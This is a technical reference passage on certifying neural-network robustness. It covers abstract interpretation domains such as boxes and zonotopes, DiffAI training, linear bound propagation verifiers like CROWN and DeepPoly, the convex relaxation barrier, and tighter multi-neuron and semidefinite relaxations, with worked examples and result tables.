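Mirman, Gehr and Vechev also train against a set that contains everything the network can output, but they build it without a linear program or a dual. They carry a simple shape, such as a box, through the network one operation at a time, and enlarge it wherever the true set of values doesn't fit. They then use the worst point of the final shape in the training loss. The underlying theory, abstract interpretation, was about forty years old by 2018 and was designed for ordinary computer programs.

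### Abstract interpretation in program analysis

In 1973, Radhia Cousot attended a summer school where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct. His proofs relied on invariants, statements about a program's variables that hold whenever execution reaches a certain point, and he invented them by hand. Patrick Cousot (2024) recalls in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* that she wanted to calculate the invariants instead, and began with intervals to make the computation feasible.

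Loops were the main obstacle. If a program sets $i = 1$ and then adds 1 for as long as $i < m$, an interval analysis finds that $i$ lies in $[1, 1]$, then $[1, 2]$, then $[1, 3]$, and might continue for millions of steps. The Cousots' solution, called widening, pushes any bound that keeps moving to its largest possible value. The result is imprecise but still true, and further passes can sharpen it. The networks in this field have no loops, so one pass from input to output completes the analysis. The difficulty is their size, since each of many thousands of neurons can add a little error.

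Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, turned the idea into a general theory. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a computer can store, such as boxes. The concretization function $\gamma$ maps a stored shape $d$ to the set of points it represents, and the abstraction function $\alpha$ maps a set of points to a shape that encloses it. For each operation $f$ there is an abstract transformer $f^\#$, which works on shapes instead of points. It is sound if

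$$f(\gamma(d)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(d)),$$

so that the new shape contains every result the operation can produce from points in the old one.

Sound transformers compose. If a network applies $f_1$ and then $f_2$, using the condition twice gives

$$f_2(f_1(\gamma(d))) \subseteq f_2(\gamma(f_1^\#(d))) \subseteq \gamma(f_2^\#(f_1^\#(d))).$$

The same argument extends to any number of layers, so analysing a new kind of layer only requires proving that layer's transformer sound.

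### Boxes, zonotopes and hybrids

A box stores a centre $c$ and a radius $r$ for each neuron. For an affine layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the rule is

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the bounds $\ell = c - r$ and $u = c + r$ into $\max(0, \ell)$ and $\max(0, u)$.

Each rule gives the smallest box that contains the true results, but boxes lose a lot of information because they do not capture relations between neurons. The small network used earlier has $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ equals $2x_1$, so it lies between −2 and 2. A box records only that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between −2 and 2, so even before any ReLU is applied, the best bound it gives on their sum is −4 to 4.

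A zonotope avoids it by letting neurons share error terms. It writes the value of each neuron $v$ as

$$\hat{v} = c_v + \sum_{j=1}^{m} E_{vj}\, e_j, \qquad e_j \in [-1, 1].$$

In the small network, $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, so $h_1 = e_1 + e_2$ and $h_2 = e_1 - e_2$. Adding them cancels $e_2$ and leaves $2e_1$, which gives the correct range. For any affine layer the rule is $c' = Wc + b$ and $E' = WE$, and it is exact, because the new zonotope contains the images of the points in the old one and nothing else. To get bounds for one neuron, add up the absolute values of its coefficients:

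$$\ell = c_v - \sum_j |E_{vj}|, \qquad u = c_v + \sum_j |E_{vj}|.$$

This precision takes more memory. A box needs two numbers per neuron, but a zonotope for an MNIST image starts with 784 error terms, one per pixel, and each unstable ReLU adds another.

Mirman and colleagues therefore used a hybrid zonotope, which gives each neuron some shared error terms and one private term $\beta_v$:

$$\hat{v} = c_v + r_v\,\beta_v + \sum_{j=1}^{m} E_{vj}\, e_j, \qquad \beta_v, e_j \in [-1, 1].$$

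An affine layer transforms the private part as it would a box and the shared part as it would a zonotope, so $r' = |W|\,r$ and $E' = WE$. With $m = 0$ the hybrid is a box. Increasing $m$ makes it more precise but takes more computation.

### AI2, the verifier that came first

The first tool to apply this theory to large networks only verified them. It was AI2, which Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, presented in 2018 as the first scalable analyser for networks with convolutional and max-pooling layers. (A max-pooling layer divides its input into small rectangles and keeps the largest value in each.)

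To handle a ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape in two where the neuron's input is zero, sets the neuron to zero on the negative part, leaves the positive part alone, and encloses both parts in one new shape. Max pooling works similarly, with one case for each position the largest value could have. Cutting or combining zonotopes doesn't usually give a zonotope, so each of these steps has to add extra points. AI2 can add fewer extra points by keeping a union of several zonotopes instead of merging them all.

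How many properties AI2 could prove depended heavily on the choice of domain. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it proved 11 of 60 robustness properties with boxes, 43 with zonotopes and 45 with unions of up to 64 zonotopes. General convex polyhedra would have been more precise still, but they took several days on even the smallest networks. Reluplex, the complete verifier, proved none of the 60 properties within its limit of one hour each, although it found counterexamples to some. AI2 also proved properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons.

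Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare training methods that other researchers had designed to make networks resist attacks. They trained the same MNIST network with each method and, for 20 images, measured how far they could move each image in the direction of a simple attack before the proof failed. The average distance was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for one trained on PGD attacks. So a training method could make a network much easier to certify even if it wasn't designed to do so. The natural next step was to train directly for certification, but AI2's treatment of ReLUs was too slow to repeat for every image in every training step.

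### Faster rules for the ReLU

Mirman and colleagues replaced the case distinction with formulas. Only unstable neurons need an approximation. For an unstable neuron with input $\hat{x}$ between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, two of their rules are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{zBox:} \quad & \hat{y} = \frac{u}{2} + \frac{u}{2}\,\eta, \\ \text{zDiag:} \quad & \hat{y} = \hat{x} - \frac{\ell}{2} - \frac{\ell}{2}\,\eta, \end{aligned}$$

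where $\eta$ is a new error term between −1 and 1.

On the graph of the ReLU, zBox is a horizontal strip from 0 to $u$. It discards everything the zonotope recorded about how the neuron relates to other neurons. The zDiag strip slopes upwards between the lines $y = x$ and $y = x - \ell$. It is sound because $\max(0, x)$ is never below $x$ and exceeds $x$ by at most $-\ell$. zDiag keeps all the old error terms, but it allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

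The other two rules combine these. For each neuron, zSwitch uses the narrower strip, from zDiag if $-\ell < u$ and from zBox otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can flip this choice and make the enclosure jump, which makes gradient descent harder. The zSmooth rule takes a weighted average of the two strips, so the enclosure changes gradually. In the hybrid domain, the new error goes into the neuron's private term and the number of shared terms stays fixed. The hybrid versions are hSwitch and hSmooth.

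Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented DeepZ, a verifier with a better rule. They considered strips of every slope from 0 to 1 and proved that the one with the smallest area is

$$\hat{y} = \lambda \hat{x} + \mu + \mu\,\eta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - \ell}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-u\ell}{2(u - \ell)}.$$

The height of a strip shows how uncertain the output remains once the input is known.

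| Bounds on the input | zBox | zDiag | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.1 to 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| −2 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.095 |

The DeepZ strip always has the smallest height of the three, but zSwitch does almost as well when one bound is close to zero. DeepZ therefore helps most with neurons whose bounds are far from zero on both sides.

Wong and Kolter get the same strip by fixing $\alpha = u/(u - \ell)$, but they pass weights backwards from the output, while Mirman, Gehr and Vechev carry the zonotope's error terms forwards.

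### Why neither boxes nor zonotopes are always better

In the small network, $y = \max(0, h_1) + \max(0, h_2)$ and both ReLU inputs have bounds of −2 and 2. The true range of $y$ is 0 to 2.

| Rule | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Sum $y$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes or zBox | $1 + \eta_1$ | $1 + \eta_2$ | $2 + \eta_1 + \eta_2$ | 0 to 4 |
| zDiag | $e_1 + e_2 + 1 + \eta_1$ | $e_1 - e_2 + 1 + \eta_2$ | $2e_1 + 2 + \eta_1 + \eta_2$ | −2 to 6 |
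| DeepZ | $\frac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2 + 1 + \eta_1)$ | $\frac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2 + 1 + \eta_2)$ | $e_1 + 1 + \frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2)$ | −1 to 3 |

Of the two, only DeepZ could prove the network safe if outputs of 3.5 or more were unsafe, and only boxes could if the unsafe outputs were those of −0.5 or less. A verifier can run both and keep the tighter bound at each end, which here gives a range of 0 to 3.

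The zDiag range is wider than the box range at both ends, even though zDiag keeps more information about how the neurons are related. Its strips are as tall as the box's, and the retained term $2e_1$ adds to the width. An equal blend of zBox and zDiag gives a range of −1 to 5, which is narrower than zDiag's but wider than DeepZ's.

### Turning the analysis into a loss

The rules for boxes and hybrid zonotopes consist of matrix products, absolute values and maxima. Standard machine-learning software can differentiate all of these and run them on a GPU, so the whole analysis can be part of the training objective. Mirman and colleagues therefore called their approach differentiable abstract interpretation and their system DiffAI.

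For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, let $z_j$ be the output score of class $j$. DiffAI encloses each difference $z_j - z_y$ and takes the largest upper bound:

$$w(x, y) = \max_{j \neq y} \; \text{upper bound of } (z_j - z_y).$$

If $w$ is negative, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the box around the image, and the network is certified there. Bounding the difference $z_j - z_y$ directly is better than comparing separate bounds on the scores. Suppose $z_j = e_1$ and $z_y = 1.5 + e_1$. Their ranges, −1 to 1 and 0.5 to 2.5, overlap, but the difference is always −1.5 because the shared term cancels.

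The training loss combines this worst case with ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy}(f(x), y) + \kappa\,\phi(w(x, y)).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between accuracy and provable robustness. The hinge-type penalty $\phi$ stays small while $w$ is well below zero and grows steadily as $w$ rises from there. Wong and Kolter's objective contained only the worst-case part.

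Because a certificate depends on the final weights and not on how they were found, one can train a network with a domain that takes little compute and then certify it with a more precise one.

### Experiments with DiffAI

The largest network Mirman and colleagues used on MNIST is ConvSuper, which is convolutional and has about 88,500 hidden neurons. They evaluated their networks on 500 test images and got the following results at a perturbation radius of 0.1.

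| Measure | Error | Images out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 1.0% | 5 |
| PGD error | 2.8% | 14 |
| Certified error with hSwitch | 3.6% | 18 |
| Certified error with boxes | 11.8% | 59 |

Every row uses the same weights, so hSwitch certifies 41 images that boxes cannot. Only four images are neither successfully attacked nor certified by hSwitch. Because the sample is small, the 3.6% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it cannot be distinguished from the 3.67% that Wong and colleagues reported for their large MNIST network.

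Training with boxes didn't always work. In one Fashion-MNIST experiment, it produced a network with a clean error of 91.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Training with hSmooth on the same task gave 15.6%. Perhaps the boxes were so wide that the penalty outweighed the ordinary loss. A network that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust, and training on too loose a bound can push the weights towards such a network.

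Singh and colleagues used DeepZ as a second check on networks trained with DiffAI, testing the first 100 images of each test set. For ConvSuper at a radius of 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties in an average of 133 seconds each. For a smaller MNIST network, with 34,688 hidden neurons, it also proved 97% at 0.1, but only 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. For a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, it proved 50% at 0.006, about one and a half of the 255 steps in a colour channel.

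These certificates also account for rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a mathematically valid bound can come out slightly too small when computed. DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up.

### Cost and generality compared with the dual method

Propagating a box requires one pass for the centres and one for the radii, so training with boxes takes only a few times as long as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter's exact algorithm requires much more computation because it builds large matrices. A hybrid zonotope with one shared term per pixel also needs an entry for every pair of pixel and neuron. It avoids the extra matrices for unstable neurons by storing their errors in the private terms, which makes its bounds looser than those of a full zonotope.

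Abstract interpretation also makes it easy to change one part of the analysis without touching the rest. A new operation needs only one new transformer, and DeepZ added transformers for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU. The input region doesn't have to be a box. Gehr and colleagues measured robustness along an attack direction by using a line segment, which a zonotope represents exactly with a single error term. Wong and colleagues' dual rules were modular too, and by mid-2018 they covered residual networks, so DiffAI's clearer advantage was that its users could choose between a more precise analysis and a faster one.

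*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, published in 2019, gives DiffAI results on all 10,000 MNIST test images for a network with 4,804 hidden neurons. Wong and Kolter had used an MNIST architecture of this size, so their results can be compared directly with DiffAI's.

| Epsilon | Training method | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Dual bound | 1.26% | 4.48% |
| 0.1 | DiffAI, 2019 version | 2.2% | 4.5% |
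| 0.3 | Dual bound | 11.40% | 35.03% |
| 0.3 | DiffAI, 2019 version | 3.4% | 10.7% |

At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the certified errors are practically equal, and the dual method has the lower clean error. At 0.3, DiffAI is far ahead on both measures. Tjeng and colleagues found that the dual-trained network's true worst-case error was 25.79%, so DiffAI's lead came from a more robust network and not from better proofs. Improved training schedules may explain part of the lead, since researchers had learned by then to enlarge the perturbation radius gradually during training.

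### Deeper networks

Mirman, Singh and Vechev wrote the 2019 paper to extend DiffAI to much deeper networks. In a network with 18 layers, the bounds can grow exponentially from layer to layer until the numbers overflow, leaving no usable loss. To address this, they borrow a technique from program verification, where programmers add annotations that help the proof but don't affect how the program runs. They insert "abstract layers" that alter the hybrid zonotope passing through them without changing the network's outputs.

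A correlation layer converts the private error terms of selected neurons into shared ones. This leaves the set of points unchanged but lets later affine layers cancel these errors against each other. One version selects the neurons with the largest upper bounds. A decorrelation layer merges the least important shared terms into the private ones to save time. A DeepLoss layer adds a penalty in the middle of the network when the ranges of different neurons overlap too much, so that training can tighten the bounds before they overflow.

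The paper also introduces a small language for describing training schedules. One useful schedule trains on small boxes around random points in the allowed region and gradually enlarges the boxes until they fill the region.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. On ResNet-Tiny, a residual network with 312,000 neurons, a few well-placed abstract layers raised the certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% under one training schedule, but training time rose from 130 to 220 seconds per epoch (one pass through the data). Under the simplest schedule, the same layers lowered the certified accuracy from 19.6% to 19.2%. The schedule mattered more for the 18-layer SkipNet-18. Under the simplest schedule, training failed and accuracy stayed at 10.2%, but sampling small boxes gave an accuracy of 28.5% and a certified accuracy of 20.5%.

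The table lists the best result for each large network, along with two plain convolutional networks from the paper's appendix.

| Network | Neurons | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | – | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| ConvLargeIBP | 229,576 | – | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 303 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 260 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
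| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 233 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 527 | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 176 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 727 | 36.4% | 21.9% |

Networks this large had not been trained and certified before; the largest in earlier work had about 230,000 neurons. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 didn't need abstract layers. Mirman, Singh and Vechev suggest that the skip connections in these networks let training begin with what is effectively a smaller network and bring in the other layers later.

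But the larger networks were no more robust. ConvSmall, with fewer than 5,000 neurons, beat all six deeper networks on both clean and certified accuracy. Loose certificates explain little of this, at least for SkipNet-18. An attack reduced that network's accuracy to 23.8%, and the verifier certified 21.2% of the test images, so a perfect verifier could have raised certified accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points.

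## How tight can a convex relaxation be?

Wong and Kolter's method and DiffAI both replace each unstable ReLU with a region between straight lines, and by 2019 researchers had shown that the two methods' bounds belong to the same family. There is a limit to how tight any bound in this family can be, whichever lines the verifier chooses. Later relaxations get past this limit by considering several neurons together, or several inputs of one neuron together.

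### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons and substitutes these back until only the input remains. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, presented a version called CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, presented one called DeepPoly. For ReLU networks the two do almost exactly the same thing. If an unstable neuron has input $h$ with bounds $\ell$ and $u$, they place its output between two lines:

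$$\alpha h \;\le\; \max(0, h) \;\le\; \frac{u(h - \ell)}{u - \ell}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can choose its slope $\alpha$.

Suppose we want an upper bound on an output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. The verifier replaces every neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and every neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is never smaller than the true output, and it is linear in the neurons of the layer before. Repeating this step at each layer eventually gives a linear function of the input, $a^T x + b$. Over a box with centre $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$, its largest value is

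$$a^T x_0 + b + \epsilon \lVert a \rVert_1 .$$

For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles. The lines depend on $\ell$ and $u$, so the verifier first computes $\ell$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron by the same procedure, one layer at a time. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the total work grows as $m^2 n^3$. Zhang and colleagues still processed a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

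The worked example in the DeepPoly paper starts with the same two ReLUs as the small network used throughout this reference, with outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$. The next layer computes the sum $p = z_1 + z_2$ and the difference $q = z_1 - z_2$. The sum is the small network's output $y$. Substituting the lines gives $p \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, the same bound as Wong and Kolter's dual network, while the interval bound is 4.

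The example's two final outputs are $\max(0, p) + \max(0, q) + 1$ and $\max(0, q)$, and the aim is to prove that the first is always larger. DeepPoly bounds the first between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first is always larger. But when DeepPoly bounds the difference between the outputs, the term $\max(0, q)$ cancels and leaves $\max(0, p) + 1$, which is at least 1.

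Only one of a triangle's two lower edges is kept, because keeping both would give two possible substitutions for each neuron that needs a lower bound. An expression with 20 such neurons would then have more than a million versions.

Wong and Kolter's backward pass is a special case, because it makes this same choice between an upper and a lower line for unstable neurons. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that one algorithm covers several methods, which differ only in how they set $\alpha$. Wong and Kolter's training bound, DeepZ, and Fast-Lin, a verifier that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, all use $\alpha = u/(u - \ell)$.

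### What the free slope adds

CROWN and DeepPoly set $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. The slope is 1 if the neuron's range is mostly positive and 0 if it is mostly negative.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gain over Fast-Lin on 100 test images per network. For each image, they computed the largest perturbation radius at which they could prove the network would not switch to one randomly chosen wrong class. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average radius rose 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The computation took roughly twice as long as with Fast-Lin. The improved CIFAR-10 radius is still less than half of one of the 255 steps in a colour channel.

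The relaxation with the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound on the output. In the small network, both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 give equal areas. With a slope of 1, the lower bound is $y \ge h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1 \ge -2$. With a slope of 0, it is $y \ge 0$, which is exact. CROWN and DeepPoly are nearly identical verifiers, but CROWN's published rule chooses 1 in a tie and DeepPoly's chooses 0, so their lower bounds on this network differ by 2.

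A verifier can instead optimize the slopes. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any step. α-CROWN, a 2021 algorithm, does this with separate slopes for each quantity it bounds. If the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the exact optimum of the linear program built from triangles, because the slopes are the free variables of its dual. Optimizing them therefore replaces a slow solver with operations that run well on a GPU. Recomputing the hidden neurons' bounds with better slopes can tighten the result further.

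But no choice of slope improves the small network's upper bound of 3, because that bound uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

### How the error accumulates

Suppose another layer follows the small network, with a neuron whose input is $a = 2.5 - y$. The true value of $y$ never exceeds 2, so $a$ is always positive and the neuron is always on. But the computed upper bound on $y$ is 3, so the computed lower bound on $a$ is −0.5. The verifier therefore treats the neuron as unstable and uses an unnecessary triangle relaxation for it. The next neuron has input $b = 0.4 - \max(0, a)$.

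| Quantity | True range | Computed range | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | – |
| $a = 2.5 - y$ | 0.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | always on, but treated as unstable |
| $\max(0, a)$ | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 | – |
| $b = 0.4 - \max(0, a)$ | −2.1 to −0.1 | −2.1 to 0.4 | always off, but treated as unstable |
| $\max(0, b)$ | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | – |

The two later neurons are linear over this input region, so an analysis with exact bounds would introduce no error there. All the looseness comes from the first layer, whose overly wide bounds make a second-layer neuron look unstable. That neuron's triangle then allows outputs the neuron never produces, and these make the third-layer neuron look unstable too. Wider bounds also loosen the relaxation of neurons that really are unstable, because they make the triangles taller.

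The appendix to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* distinguishes three causes of loose bounds. Each neuron's triangle depends only on that neuron's own range, so it ignores how neurons in the same layer vary together. Each layer's bounds rely on the bounds of earlier layers, which makes very deep and recurrent networks especially difficult. Each unstable neuron also adds its own error. The paper suggests that fixing any one of these could tighten the bounds.

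Yang and colleagues are right that relaxation error accumulates across layers, but how much accumulates also depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons. Wong and Kolter's training leaves few unstable neurons, so error enters in few places. Many controller properties cover large input regions, which make more neurons unstable.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues) examines how much this family of methods could improve. It covers every method that replaces each nonlinear layer separately with a convex set. For a ReLU layer, the tightest such set consists of one triangle per unstable neuron.

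Their theorem applies to any feedforward network whose activation functions act on separate groups of neurons, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh do. Fix such a network, a convex input region, valid bounds on the hidden neurons and a linear function of the output to minimize. Three values are then equal:

- the minimum under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation
- the optimum of that relaxation's dual
- the optimum of the dual built directly from the original, unrelaxed problem

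The theorem shows that the last of these gives no improvement, although it had looked more promising because it starts from the true network instead of a relaxed one. Every method in the family therefore has the same limit on tightness, which for a ReLU network is the bound given by the triangle linear program.

The theorem doesn't determine how far this ceiling is from the true value, so Salman and colleagues measured it. They solved linear programs to bound every hidden neuron, then another for each wrong class. This took a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some of their results on the MNIST test set for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver had a limit of one hour per problem, so some of its entries are ranges.

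| Training | Epsilon | PGD error | Worst-case error from exact solver | Certified error, best linear program | Certified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

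In the first two rows, the best possible linear program closed only about 18% of the gap between the PGD error and Wong and Kolter's bound. For the network trained on attacks, the exact solver proved robustness on images that no method in this family can certify, and these made up at least 27% of the test set. The barrier matters even for a network with only 200 hidden neurons.

The barrier matters much less for networks trained on the bound. In the last row, the best linear program comes within a third of a percentage point of the exact answer. That network is of little use, though, since it misclassifies 39% of unperturbed digits.

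A second experiment compared the largest radius that each method could certify with the smallest at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times larger for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times larger for networks trained on the bound. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger for all the networks. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, and some of the gap may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

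### Relaxing several neurons together

The small network shows what the triangles leave out. Its two ReLU inputs each range from −2 to 2, but they can't both be large at once, because

$$|h_1| + |h_2| = |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2| = 2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) \le 2 .$$

Since $\max(0, h) = (h + |h|)/2$, this gives a bound on the sum of the two neurons:

$$z_1 + z_2 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} + \frac{|h_1| + |h_2|}{2} \le \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 1 \le 2 .$$

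Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives the same expression with 2 in place of the 1, which leads to the bound of 3. The joint inequality is still linear, so a linear program can use it to find the exact maximum.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. Their framework, k-ReLU, jointly relaxes groups of $k$ neurons in the same layer and can add the resulting inequalities to existing verifiers. The verifier kPoly uses this framework.

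Larger groups capture more relations but quickly take much longer to compute. A group of $k$ unstable neurons has up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off states, and the verifier has to find the smallest convex set that contains all of them, in a space with two dimensions per neuron. A layer with 100 unstable neurons also has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to choose from. In practice, a verifier uses only some of the possible small groups. PRIMA, a 2022 successor to kPoly, replaced the exact convex sets with approximations that are faster to compute, which let it use many overlapping groups. It also handles sigmoid and tanh.

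Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found another way past the barrier in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020). They still relax one neuron at a time, but they relax the affine map and the ReLU together. The triangle depends only on the neuron's total input $h$, whereas their relaxation depends on each of the values that add up to $h$. In the small network, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, it includes the inequalities

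$$\max(0, x_1 + x_2) \le 1 + x_2, \qquad \max(0, x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2 .$$

Adding these makes $x_2$ cancel and gives $y \le 2$, which is again exact, even though neither inequality involves the other neuron.

A neuron with $n$ inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the method adds them only as needed. It can find the one that the current solution violates most in time proportional to $n$. The group built two verifiers on this relaxation, one with a linear programming solver and one that uses fast propagation. In their experiments, even the fast one verified more than the strongest possible method limited by the triangle. This is consistent with the 2019 barrier theorem, which covers only methods that relax the ReLU separately from the affine map before it.

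### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The output $z$ of a neuron with input $h$ is the only number that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge h, \qquad z^2 = zh .$$

The relaxation treats each product of two variables as a new unknown and arranges these unknowns in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, because any matrix of averages of such products has this property. This captures relations between every pair of neurons without having to select groups of neurons.

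On the small network, the semidefinite bound is $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41, between the triangle bound and the true maximum. The relaxation can mix the two corners $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, where the ReLU inputs are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. It assigns outputs of $(1.71, 0.71)$ at the first corner and $(0.71, 1.71)$ at the second. The equation $z^2 = zh$ fails for both neurons at both corners, but it holds on average over them, which is all the relaxation requires.

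The triangle can give a better bound than the semidefinite relaxation when a layer has a single neuron. But the main disadvantage of the semidefinite approach is the size of its matrix, which has one row and one column per neuron. For Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, the matrix would have over 23 million entries, and general solvers become impractical well before that size.

In *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming* (2020), Dathathri and colleagues reduced the memory required, so that it grew in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. Any choice of dual variables gives a valid bound here too, so they improved the dual step by step with operations much like ordinary forward and backward passes. They tested networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify, for which a tighter relaxation can make the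 difference between a useless certificate and a useful one. Compared with earlier scalable methods, certified accuracy rose from 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network.

### Which functions can be certified at all?

Many networks can usually compute the same function, and some are easier to analyse than others. A loose bound may therefore come from the network rather than the relaxation. Several theorems address whether a network that gives tight bounds always exists. Their conclusions can seem contradictory because the theorems differ in what they fix first.

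In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that interval bounds, the loosest of the common relaxations, can closely match a continuous function's range if the network is chosen well. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a single ReLU network with the following property for every box $B$ in the region. If $f$ ranges from $l$ to $u$ on $B$, interval analysis of the network gives a range that contains $[l + \delta, u - \delta]$ and lies within $[l - \delta, u + \delta]$.

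For classification, this means that if there is some space between the regions that need different labels, a network exists for which plain intervals certify every region. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022) extended the result to many other activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. Their construction needs a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also proved that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient procedure can construct such networks in general, so training may not find a certifiable network even when one exists.

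Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the network can be built to suit a requirement fixed in advance. Regions with different labels may lie arbitrarily close together, and although each particular gap has a network that intervals can certify, no one network works for all gaps.

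The same paper has a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, it gives a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, that no such network can provably classify at that radius with intervals.

A stricter requirement is that the computed range be exactly right for every input box, with no tolerance. Consider $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Intervals give a range of 0 to 2, because each ReLU can reach 1. Triangles give

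$$|x| \le \frac{x + 1}{2} + \frac{-x + 1}{2} = 1,$$

which is exact, and the same cancellation works for any other interval. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, compared the common relaxations by this standard. They found that tighter relaxations can exactly analyse networks for a larger class of functions of one variable.

With more than one input, triangles fail too. The paper proves that there are convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions for which no ReLU network has an exact triangle analysis on every box. The maximum of two numbers gives a sense of the difficulty. Written as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, it has a triangle bound of

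$$x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 \le 2,$$

although the true maximum is 1. This particular calculation covers only one way of writing the function, whereas the theorem covers all networks. It doesn't rule out close approximations, which the 2020 result guarantees even for intervals.

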